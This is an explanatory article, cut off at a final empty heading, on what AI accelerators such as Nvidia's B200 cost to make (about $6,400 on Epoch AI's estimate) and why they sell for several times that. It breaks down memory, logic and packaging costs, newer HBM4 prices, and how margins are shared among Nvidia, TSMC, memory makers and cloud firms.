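# What AI accelerators cost to make, why they sell for more, and who gets access to compute

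## What is an AI accelerator, and which cost and price are being compared?

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train and run AI models, work that consists mostly of vast numbers of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. An accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load and sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Chips, and the time to run them, make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

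An AI accelerator sells for several times what its parts, fabrication and assembly cost. The multiple depends a good deal on which price and cost are compared, and published comparisons often mix different kinds of each.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For nearly all leading accelerators, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia orders wafers from TSMC, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Each wafer holds a few dozen large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC prints the finest patterns on them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some dies are faulty, and the share that work is called the yield. Because the foundry charges by the wafer,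 faulty dies raise the cost of each working one.

A logic die can't run at full speed if data reaches it too slowly, so the package also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The memory goes to TSMC, which joins dies and stacks into one unit in a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS). Accelerator output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI describes HBM as the most expensive component of an accelerator and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

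Nvidia then sells the finished accelerators, either as modules to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro or already installed in its own servers and racks. Most end up with hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data-centre fleets. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller specialist clouds, or neoclouds, buy much of the rest. Both kinds of cloud rent time on the hardware to companies that would rather not own it.

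Some accelerators are produced differently. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. The Chinese company Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

Nvidia leads the market on every measure, though by different margins. At the end of 2025 it accounted for about half of all accelerators sold to date, two thirds of the computing capacity in use and about 80% of that quarter's spending, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Google came second, with about 22% of the capacity shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, followed by AMD and Amazon at about 5% each and Huawei at 3%, based on shipments in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. More recent figures for Nvidia range from about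 three-fifths of AI computing power, in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), to about 90% of the accelerator market, in 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). The 90% figure probably leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use.

### Four prices

The price quoted in headlines is usually for the bare module, which is the finished package on its board, without a server. Nvidia seems to have stopped publishing list prices for its flagship AI products after 2020, so outsiders estimate them from press reports, analysts and executives' remarks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that its B200 would sell for between $30,000 and $40,000. For the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, Huang later gave totals of $100 billion in revenue and 4 million GPUs outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI used Nvidia's accounts to estimate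 a price closer to $30,000, and could not fully explain the difference. The two figures differ by about a fifth, even though they are for the most widely used AI chip of its day, and errors of that size should be expected in this field.

A module only works inside a server, and the server price also covers ordinary processors, networking, cooling and a chassis. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a server with eight H100s sold for about $270,000, which is 38% more than the $195,000 for the GPUs alone. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly ships in whole racks. The common rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Analysts' estimates of its price range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU.

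Huang's module price is roughly five to six times Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 to produce a B200. The top of the rack range is nearly eight times that estimate, but the rack price also covers processors, switches and cabling, and where another company has assembled the rack, part of the money never reaches Nvidia. Even the rack price leaves out the building, the cooling plant and the power connection, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out when it warns readers not to treat chip prices as the full capital cost of AI hardware.

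Companies that rent accelerators pay a third price, in dollars per accelerator per hour. It has to cover the owner's spending on all of the above, plus electricity, staff, finance and whatever profit the market allows. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rental terms ranging from on-demand use to five-year contracts, so a given chip has no single rate. Advertised rates also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions at neoclouds put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200 in early December, the index provider Ornn reported $8.92 an hour and SemiAnalysis reported $6.62, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

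The price per unit of computation is the price that matters most to anyone who wants work done. It is the chip's price divided by its performance. Epoch AI measures performance as the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits has the same measured performance.

### Why chips get dearer while computation gets cheaper

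Nvidia's flagship chip of 2016, the P100, launched at $5,700. The H100 launched in 2022 at $34,000, six times as much, but it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies about a hundred times the P100's performance. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that began shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

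AI accelerators improve from one generation to the next because designers improve the architecture, foundries fit more transistors into the same area, and developers learn to use less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, but there is little precision left to cut, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the accelerators sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same rate in November 2026. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought Hopper chips at prices that barely changed,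 and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell chips.

Buyers who care about how much work a chip does will pay more for it if its performance has risen by more than its price. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 sold for between $38,000 and $49,000 in 2025, compared with about $26,000 for an H100, and did 2.3 times as much computation per dollar. Most of the benefit of better engineering went to buyers as cheaper computation, and some went to Nvidia and its suppliers as a higher price per chip. A falling price per unit of computation is therefore compatible with a wide gap between a chip's price and what it costs to make, and isn't evidence that the gap is closing.

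The 49% figure has two limitations. First, it is based on peak performance from specification sheets, and useful output can grow at a very different rate. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Second, it counts some costs as prices. On Epoch AI's numbers, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, partly because the TPU figure is what Google pays Broadcom, while the Nvidia figure includes Nvidia's own profit. An outside customer would probably pay more for the same TPU. Google and Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to such customers, but the data don't yet include those sales.

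The trend applies to buyers, not renters. The rent of a B200 rose by 40% in the three months to early December 2026 on Ornn's index, and by 20% on SemiAnalysis's. Because the chip itself didn't change, the price of computation rose by the same percentage for anyone renting it. What AI companies charge for output is a separate price. They bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026.

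### Cost, margin and markup

The terms for cost and profit are easiest to keep apart with an invented good that sells for 100.

| Item, per unit sold | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale price | 100 |
| Production cost | 20 |
| Suppliers' profit within the production cost | 8 |
| Resource cost | 12 |
| Research, sales and administration | 15 |
| Operating profit | 65 |

Production cost is what the seller pays for the parts, fabrication, assembly and testing of one more unit. In this example it is 20, and the price is 100. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production cost, which is 80%. Markup here means price divided by production cost, so it is fivefold. Some writers subtract the cost first and would call this a 400% markup. Operating margin is the share of the price left after also subtracting research, sales and administration costs, which is 65%.

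The markup, meaning price divided by cost, equals 1 divided by (1 − gross margin), so it grows faster as the margin rises. At a margin of 50% the price is twice the cost, at 75% four times, at 80% five times and at 90% ten times. Going from 75% to 80% therefore raises the price by a quarter if the cost stays the same. The formula can also be used to estimate prices. The memory in the H200, an updated H100, costs about $1,000 more, and Epoch AI estimates that a seller applying a 75% margin to that extra memory would charge about $4,000 more for the chip. Nvidia doesn't have to price each component that way.

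Companies do not report the margin on individual accelerators in their accounts. Nvidia reports its results for broad lines of business, and its data-centre revenue includes networking equipment, some software and some rented computing as well as GPUs. Its company-wide margin is therefore only a rough guide to the margin on a B200.

Resource cost is the 20 that the seller pays minus the profit that other companies in the supply chain make from it. If the foundry, the memory makers and the rest make a profit of 8 between them, the labour, materials, energy and machinery that went into the unit cost 12, and the good sells for more than eight times that. Resource cost shows how far the price could fall if no one in the chain earned a profit, but it is unsuitable for predicting what anyone will charge, since a supplier with no prospect of profit would not build the next factory.

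Production cost is also a marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Designing the chip and writing its software are fixed costs, which are the same whether the company sells a thousand units or a million. Suppose the 15 for research, sales and administration in the table is 15 million spread over a million units. If the company sells only 100,000 units, that becomes 150 a unit, and the company loses 70 on every sale despite an 80% gross margin. A high gross margin therefore brings a high profit only if the company sells enough units. Nvidia has that volume. Its sales for 2026 could reach $428 billion, most of them data-centre products, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026).

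Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on which company is paying it. A factory is a fixed cost for TSMC, which has to pay for the building and the lithography machines before it sells any wafers. The price of each wafer Nvidia buys includes a share of that expense, so for Nvidia the factory is part of the marginal cost of every accelerator.

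## What does it cost to make one accelerator?

Nvidia does not publish what it pays to make an accelerator, so outsiders have to add up the cost of the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the most detailed public estimate, with a likely range of $5,700 to $7,300. The estimate covers the finished module: two logic dies, eight stacks of memory, the package that joins them, and the board with its power parts. Readers can reproduce most of it with simple arithmetic.

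### Logic, memory and packaging

Each of the B200's two logic dies measures about 800 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia's earlier flagships had one die of that size. Patel, Xie and Tseng explained in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (2024) that problems with TSMC's first 3 nm process kept Blackwell on the same 4 nm generation as Hopper. Nvidia couldn't rely on smaller transistors to increase their number, so it doubled the silicon area.

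The cost of a die depends on how many fit on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a standard approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 88. The second term estimates how many of those dies would hang over the wafer's round edge. It divides the wafer's circumference (942 mm) by the diagonal of a square die (40 mm), which gives about 24. Subtracting these leaves 64. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a later dataset also excludes a 3 mm rim around the wafer, which would reduce the count to about 61.

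Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000, or $266 for each of its 64 dies. At a yield of 60%, about 38 of the dies work, which raises the cost to $443 per working die, or $885 for two.

Yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects land at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 60% yield on an 8 cm² die implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. If Nvidia used dies half the size, 143 would fit on a wafer and 77% would work, so two working dies would cost $307, compared with $443 for one large die. Designers accept the extra cost because data moves faster within one piece of silicon than between two.

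The B200's yield isn't public, so Epoch AI uses a range of 40% to 70%, based on other large dies from comparable processes. Two dies would cost about $1,330 at a 40% yield and $760 at 70%. The wafer price matters less than the yield, since an extra $1,000 per wafer adds only about $52 to the chip. The dies that do the arithmetic are among the cheaper parts of an accelerator.

Memory costs more than three times as much. The B200 has 192 GB of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory used in most accelerators Nvidia sold in 2025. Suppliers negotiate the price with each customer, and Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 most likely. At $15, the memory costs $2,880.

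Packaging is harder to price, because neither TSMC nor Nvidia has disclosed what a package costs. Epoch AI therefore estimates the cost from TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. It assigns 70% to 85% of that revenue to CoWoS, then attributes part of the CoWoS revenue to Nvidia based on Nvidia's 63% to 70% share of capacity. Nvidia's packages are larger and more complex than most, so the calculation allows for Nvidia paying up to 30% more per unit of capacity than the average customer. Finally, it divides the total among 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell packages, some of which are for the B300, an upgraded chip whose packaging costs 25% to 40% more. The result is about $1,100 for a B200.

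That figure may be a little low. TSMC builds many packages side by side on a 300 mm wafer, and Epoch AI later priced such a wafer at $17,000 for CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS used in Blackwell chips. The B200's two dies and eight 121 mm² memory stacks cover about 2,570 mm² without gaps. The dies-per-wafer formula, which is only rough for such large rectangles, gives about 14 packages of that size per wafer, or around $1,200 each. Gaps and failed packages would raise the cost.

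### Why failed packages are expensive

When a package fails its final test, nobody can recover the dies and memory inside it. Suppose TSMC starts 100 packages and 80 of them work. Each of the 100 contains $3,765 of dies and memory ($885 plus $2,880), so the batch contains $376,500 of parts. Dividing that by the 80 working packages gives $4,706 each, which is $941 more than the parts in one package cost.

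If the parts inside a package cost C and the packaging yield is y, the loss per good package is C × (1/y − 1). For the B200, that is about $200 at a yield of 95%, $420 at 90% and $2,030 at 65%. Memory accounts for about three quarters of the parts' value, so it also accounts for most of the value lost when packaging fails.

Epoch AI doesn't add this loss to the packaging charge, because it has already divided TSMC's revenue by the number of good packages. It also doesn't add the loss to the circuit board and power parts, because they go on only after the package has passed its tests. These auxiliary parts, final assembly and testing make up the remaining $500 or $600 of the $6,400, depending on rounding. That is within the range of $250 to $800 per chip that Epoch AI uses across different accelerators.

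| Part of a B200 | Calculation | Rebuilt cost | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2 × $17,000 ÷ (64 × 60%) | $885 | $900 |
| Memory | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | Share of TSMC's revenue ÷ packages | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| Packaging failures | $3,765 × (1 ÷ 80% − 1) | $941 | about $1,000 |
| Auxiliary parts, assembly and testing | Remainder | about $600 | about $500 |
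| Total | | $6,400 | $6,400 |

### How reliable is the $6,400?

The rebuilt version uses one value for each input, but Epoch AI uses a range of values, some more likely than others. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds up the cost. For its later dataset on chip components, Epoch AI ran 10,000 draws, according to its *FAQ*.

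The resulting cost range is narrower than the extremes would give because Epoch AI's component model draws each input independently, so the inputs rarely all take their best or worst values together. A B200 would cost about $8,800 if die yield, packaging yield and memory price all took their worst values, and about $5,300 if they all took their best. Real errors may not be independent, though, and the input ranges are the researchers' own judgement, so running more draws doesn't make them more accurate.

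Packaging yield is the least certain input. It alone accounts for $420 to $1,700 of the estimated cost, a wider range than for any other item the group priced. Blackwell was the first major high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, and Patel and colleagues had warned before it shipped that larger packages were becoming harder to handle without damage. Early yields were low, but Epoch AI says a change to a mask, one of the stencils for printing the pattern, fixed the problem by late 2024. Yields kept improving through 2025, though they probably stayed below the 95% to 99% typical of the older CoWoS-S. At a 90% yield, the B200 would cost about $5,900 to make, so the $6,400 estimate may be somewhat high for a chip from late 2025, unless higher packaging charges cancelled out the saving.

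Each $1 increase in memory's price per gigabyte adds $192 to the cost of the B200's memory and $240 to the cost of the module once failed packages are included.

The figure includes the suppliers' profits but leaves out research and development, software, networking, and the server and data centre around the chip.

When Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, the investment bank Raymond James separately estimated that the chip would cost about $6,000 to make, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar reported the figure as "in excess of $6,000". The estimate is at most 6% below $6,400. Packaging failures could easily explain the difference, since the bank made its estimate before Blackwell's packaging problems became clear, but this is a guess without a published breakdown.

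The two sources agree less well on the older Hopper chips. Epoch AI puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480, which implies roughly $2,500 for an H100 after subtracting the H200's extra $1,000 of memory. Raymond James estimated $3,320 for the H100 in 2023, although The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* warned that it was unclear what the number covered. Tom's Hardware later gave the bank's figure as $3,100. The close match on the B200 may therefore be partly luck.

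Nvidia's own accounts provide a better test. In April 2025, new export restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a Hopper chip for the Chinese market, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies record inventory at what it cost to make, not at its sale price. Separate reports put the number of unsold chips at 600,000 to 700,000, which implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. Epoch AI divided the write-off by its cost estimate for the H20 and got the same number of chips. This is good evidence that the method works for Hopper, but Hopper used the mature CoWoS-S packaging, so the B200's packaging yield remains uncertain.

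### Memory takes a growing share

Epoch AI has applied the same approach to all accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighting each chip by the number produced. The bracketed ranges show how each component's share would change if its cost alone were at the low or high end of its estimate.

| Component | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
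|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Memory's share probably rose. The 2024 and 2025 memory ranges overlap only if memory's cost was near the top of its estimated range in 2024 and near the bottom in 2025, and the estimates for the other components were wrong in the opposite direction.

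Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Nvidia made up 77% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so the combined shares mostly describe Nvidia's chips.

The main reason is that newer chips hold more memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 had 80 GB and could read it at 3.4 terabytes per second, while the GB300 has 288 GB and reads it at 8. Large models need room to store their parameters and enough speed to read them. Nvidia more than tripled the memory per GPU in under three years, while the area of logic silicon only doubled.

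Memory is 45% of the B200's cost in the breakdown above, compared with 63% in the combined figures. One reason is that the B200 estimate lists packaging failures separately, while the combined figures count memory lost in failed packages as part of the memory cost. Counted this way, memory is 56% of the B200's cost. The other reason is that by late 2025 Nvidia was mostly selling the B300, which has 50% more memory.

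### What newer chips cost

A B300 would cost about $8,600 to make if it had the same logic and auxiliary parts as a B200, packaging that cost a third more, and 288 GB of memory at $15 per gigabyte. If 90% of packages worked, the cost would fall to $7,800. At $8,600, memory would be 63% of the cost and logic 13%, the same shares as in the combined data for late 2025.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, also has 288 GB of memory per package (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, 2026), but it uses HBM4, a newer, more expensive generation of memory. Memory makers usually quote HBM prices per gigabit, and there are eight gigabits in a gigabyte. In October 2026, 凤凰网's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* reported that HBM3E cost about $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte. Samsung was asking $4 per gigabit, or $32 per gigabyte, for HBM4 to be delivered in 2027.

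Other reports give similar prices. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference in August that SK hynix had set its HBM4 price at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. If so, AMD pays 25% more than Nvidia for the same amount of memory, and the cost of making an accelerator depends on who is buying the parts. In December the research firm Bernstein forecast $32 to $40 for 2027, about twice the 2026 price, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점*. Samsung and SK hynix said they had already finished negotiating their 2027 contracts, so these prices are probably closer to the final ones than earlier forecasts were, including Bernstein's own forecast of $53 per gigabyte, reported in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026).

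*HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026), a less reliable source, reports the price of a 36 GB stack of HBM4 rising from $600 to as much as $1,300. It links this to a forecast 121% rise in HBM4 contract prices. But the research firm TrendForce had forecast that increase for the average price of all HBM, which rises partly because buyers are switching to the more expensive generation. Even so, $1,300 per stack is $36 per gigabyte, within Bernstein's range.

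The next table puts these prices into the B200 and B300 calculations, with 80% of packages working. The Rubin rows use B300 costs for everything except the memory.

| Chip and memory price | Price per GB | Memory per chip | Cost of module |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, original estimate | $15 | $2,880 | $6,400 |
| B200, HBM3E price reported in October 2026 | $12 | $2,304 | $5,700 |
| B300, price from the original estimate | $15 | $4,320 | $8,600 |
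| Rubin, 2026 price of $600 per stack | $17 | $4,800 | $9,200 |
| Rubin, reported SK hynix price for Nvidia | $32 | $9,216 | $14,700 |
| Rubin, top of Bernstein's range for 2027 | $40 | $11,520 | $17,600 |

By October 2026, higher memory prices had not made the $6,400 estimate for the B200 too low. HBM3E was, if anything, cheaper than the estimate assumed. HBM contracts usually fix prices for a year, which protected buyers from the 2026 rise in ordinary memory prices. If HBM3E also doubled in price in 2027, a B200 would cost about $8,600 to make.

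The old figure is far too low for Rubin. At the reported 2027 prices, Rubin's memory alone would cost more than an entire B200, and the module would cost more than twice as much as a B200. These totals may still be too low, because Rubin's other parts are probably more expensive too. The substrate (the base that connects the package to its board), for example, costs about $200 for a Rubin GPU, against $100 for Blackwell, according to a summary of an analyst's note in Longport. Some of the increase in memory prices is due to HBM4 costing more to make than HBM3E, as Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*. The rest is due to the memory shortage.

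Published estimates for Rubin mostly cover larger units than a single accelerator. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of a Vera Rubin Superchip, a board with two Rubin GPUs and one ordinary processor, at $38,902, of which $24,297 (62%) is memory. Most of the memory cost, $19,355, is for the ordinary processor's own memory, which comes in modules called SOCAMM2. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) also reported that the SOCAMM2 cost more than the GPUs' HBM4.

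The total seems to leave out one GPU's memory. It includes $4,943 of HBM4 "per GPU" only once, although the board has two GPUs. At $17 per gigabyte, that amount fits the 2026 price of memory for one GPU, so it is unlikely to cover both. Adding the missing memory would bring the Superchip to about $43,800.

Estimates for a complete Rubin rack, with 72 GPUs, differ much more. The brokerage GF Securities estimated that the parts cost $2.1 million, according to TrendForce. Morgan Stanley estimated $7.8 million for the rack, including $55,000 for each GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Both figures have been called a bill of materials, which normally means the cost of the parts. But as PC Gamer pointed out, Morgan Stanley's figure is an estimate of what cloud companies pay, so it includes Nvidia's margin and can't be compared with $6,400.

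Nvidia can also limit the cost by using less memory. It is reportedly moving Rubin Ultra, a later version of the chip, from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). 박 reported that Cantor's contacts gave a different reason: there isn't enough HBM for twelve layers if Nvidia is to ship about 15 million GPUs. Removing a third of the memory from a 288 GB chip would save about $3,100 at $32 per gigabyte.

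## Who receives the money between cost and price?

If a B200 sells for $35,000, the middle of the range Huang gave in 2024, and costs $6,400 to make, Nvidia keeps $28,600, a gross margin of 82%. Nearly all of the $6,400 goes to suppliers, who also make a profit on it.

The estimate from the previous section roughly shows who receives the money. It assumes that 80% of packages work and that Nvidia pays for the dies and memory lost in the rest.

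| Recipient | What Nvidia pays for | Amount per B200 | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makers | Eight memory stacks, plus losses | $3,600 | 10% |
| TSMC | Logic dies, plus losses, and packaging | $2,200 | 6% |
| Other suppliers | Board, power parts, assembly, testing | $600 | 2% |
| Nvidia | | $28,600 | 82% |

The 82% margin could be as low as 76% or as high as 86%, given Epoch AI's full cost range and a price between $30,000 and $40,000.

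### Why Nvidia reports a lower margin

Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, seven percentage points below the chip-level figure. A year earlier, closer to the period of the B200 estimate, the company-wide margin was 73.4%.

Most of the difference probably comes from what Nvidia sells alongside its chips. According to Epoch AI, most Blackwell revenue comes from larger units, such as boards and rack trays, which probably have lower margins than the chip alone. Nvidia has to buy many of the other parts from other companies. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) also notes that racks combine processors, memory and networking, which have different cost structures.

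Suppose Nvidia sells $9,800 of other hardware with each $35,000 GPU and earns a 50% margin on that hardware. Its gross profit is then $28,600 on the GPU plus $4,900 on the other hardware, or $33,500 on sales of $44,800, which is a margin of 74.8%. The $44,800 total is within the range of analysts' per-GPU price estimates for a Blackwell rack. Nvidia doesn't publish this split, so the real numbers may be quite different, but the example shows that the margin can fall from 82% to 75% under ordinary assumptions.

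Gaming chips and Nvidia's other products can't explain much of the gap, because data-centre products brought in 93% of revenue. Even if everything else had a margin of only 50%, the data-centre margin would be about 77%.

### What each company keeps

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue on research, sales and administration. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

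The other companies in the chain report their profits in different ways, some only for the whole business. The 2025 figures below come from their own results.

| Company | Stage | Measure | Business covered | Period | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | Gross | Whole company | 2025 | 53% |
| TSMC | Logic and packaging | Gross | Whole company | Third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% |
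| SK hynix | Memory | Operating | Whole company | Third quarter of 2026 | 80% |
| Micron | Memory | Operating | Whole company | Quarter to November 2025 | 45% |
| Samsung | Memory | Operating | Chip division, including its foundry | Third quarter of 2025 | 21% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators | Gross | Whole company | Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Nvidia | Accelerators | Operating | Whole company | Quarter to October 2026 | 67% |
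| Supermicro | Servers | Gross | Whole company | Quarter to September 2025 | 9% |
| Amazon | Cloud rental | Operating | Cloud division | Third quarter of 2025 | 35% |
| CoreWeave | Cloud rental | Operating | Whole company | Third quarter of 2025 | 4% |

SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won. Its operating margin was higher than even Nvidia's gross margin.

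The 80% covers all of SK hynix's memory, though, and is probably too high for the HBM in Nvidia's accelerators, because ordinary memory prices rose sharply in 2026 while annual contracts held HBM prices down. Micron's and Samsung's figures date from before most of that rise, so both companies probably earn much more now. Samsung's 21% also includes losses at its foundry.

TSMC's margin fell slightly from the previous quarter because it shipped more chips made with its new 2 nm process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Blackwell chips use an older process, and TSMC doesn't publish a margin for that process.

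Server makers have low margins because most of what they sell is expensive hardware bought from other companies. They can still make a lot of money on each unit. A 9% margin on a $3 million rack would be $270,000, or $3,750 per GPU, which is more than TSMC's entire revenue from a B200.

Profit margins vary more among cloud companies. Amazon's margin includes storage, databases and many other services besides rented accelerators. CoreWeave, a neocloud, mainly rents out GPUs and borrows heavily to buy them. Its operating profit was 4% of revenue, which was less than its interest expense, so it made a loss.

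### The B200 without its suppliers' profits

For each part of a B200, the resource cost is the price Nvidia pays multiplied by (1 − the supplier's operating margin). The operating margin is the right one to use because a supplier's research and administration are real costs.

TSMC reported an operating margin of 50.6% for the third quarter of 2025, and SK hynix reported 47%. Both figures are from around the same time as the prices in Epoch AI's estimate. The 10% figure for other suppliers is an assumption.

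| Part of a B200 | Nvidia pays | Supplier's margin | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $3,600 | 47% | $1,910 |
| Logic and packaging | $2,200 | 50.6% | $1,090 |
| Everything else | $600 | 10% | $540 |
| Total | $6,400 | | $3,540 |

On these numbers, a B200 sells for about ten times its resource cost, compared with five and a half times its production cost.

Nvidia spent about 10% of its revenue on research, sales and administration in the quarter to October 2025, equivalent to $3,600 on a $35,000 B200. That leaves Nvidia an operating profit of about $25,000 per chip, while all its suppliers together make about $2,900. Nvidia therefore gets roughly 90% of the operating profit made on the chip up to the point of sale.

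The margins have to come from the same period as the prices. SK hynix's margin reached 80% in late 2026 mainly because memory prices rose, which didn't reduce what a memory stack cost to make in 2025. Applying that margin to the 2025 price would therefore put the memory's production cost too low, at $720.

Even margins from the right period leave a sizeable error, because they cover everything the two companies sell. HBM and advanced logic were probably more profitable than average in 2025. The B200's resource cost would be $2,900 if TSMC and the memory makers both earned 60% margins on its parts, and $4,000 if they both earned 40%.

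The calculation also removes only the profits of Nvidia's direct suppliers. TSMC's costs include the price of ASML's lithography machines, which includes ASML's profit. Suppose half of the remaining $3,000 for logic, packaging and memory pays for machines and materials, and a third of that is profit for the companies that make them. Removing that profit would lower the resource cost by another $500.

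### When each seller adds a markup

A company that buys a part may add its own markup to the supplier's. If both companies can set prices well above cost, the final price can be higher than a single company doing both jobs would charge. Economists call this double marginalisation.

For example, suppose a part costs 20 to make, a finished product needs one part and nothing else, and buyers want 100 − P units at a price of P. A company that made both the part and the product would earn:

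(P − 20) × (100 − P)

This is highest at a price of 60, where the company sells 40 units and makes a profit of 1,600.

Now suppose that one company makes the part and sells it at a price of w to another, which sells the product. The second company earns (P − w) × (100 − P), so its best price is halfway between w and 100, and it orders (100 − w)/2 parts. The part maker can work this out in advance. Its own profit is therefore:

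(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2

The part maker's profit is highest when w is 60, so the final price is 80 and only 20 units are sold. The part maker earns 800 and the other company earns 400. Buyers pay a third more than they would pay the single company, and the two companies together make 1,200 instead of the single company's 1,600, because each raises its price without counting the sales the other loses.

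The two companies can avoid double marginalisation if they negotiate more than a price per part. For instance, the part maker could sell parts at 20 and charge a fixed fee, which would give the other company a reason to choose a price of 60. Nvidia likewise negotiates with a handful of suppliers and commits to large volumes in advance. Its commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The terms are mostly secret, so it's hard to tell how much double marginalisation remains.

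A shortage also changes the result. Suppose factories can make only 20 units of the product. Buyers want exactly 20 units at a price of 80, so the product sells for 80 whether the part costs 20 or 60. If the part maker raises its price from 20 to 60, the extra 40 per unit comes out of the other company's profit, and buyers pay the same as before.

The accelerator market in 2026 looks more like this second case. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that supply would limit sales at least until the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year in January 2028, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia is raising its prices, which suggests that it had been charging less than buyers would pay for the available chips. If it had already been charging the most they would pay, more expensive memory would have reduced its profit without changing its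 prices.

### How the split changed in 2026

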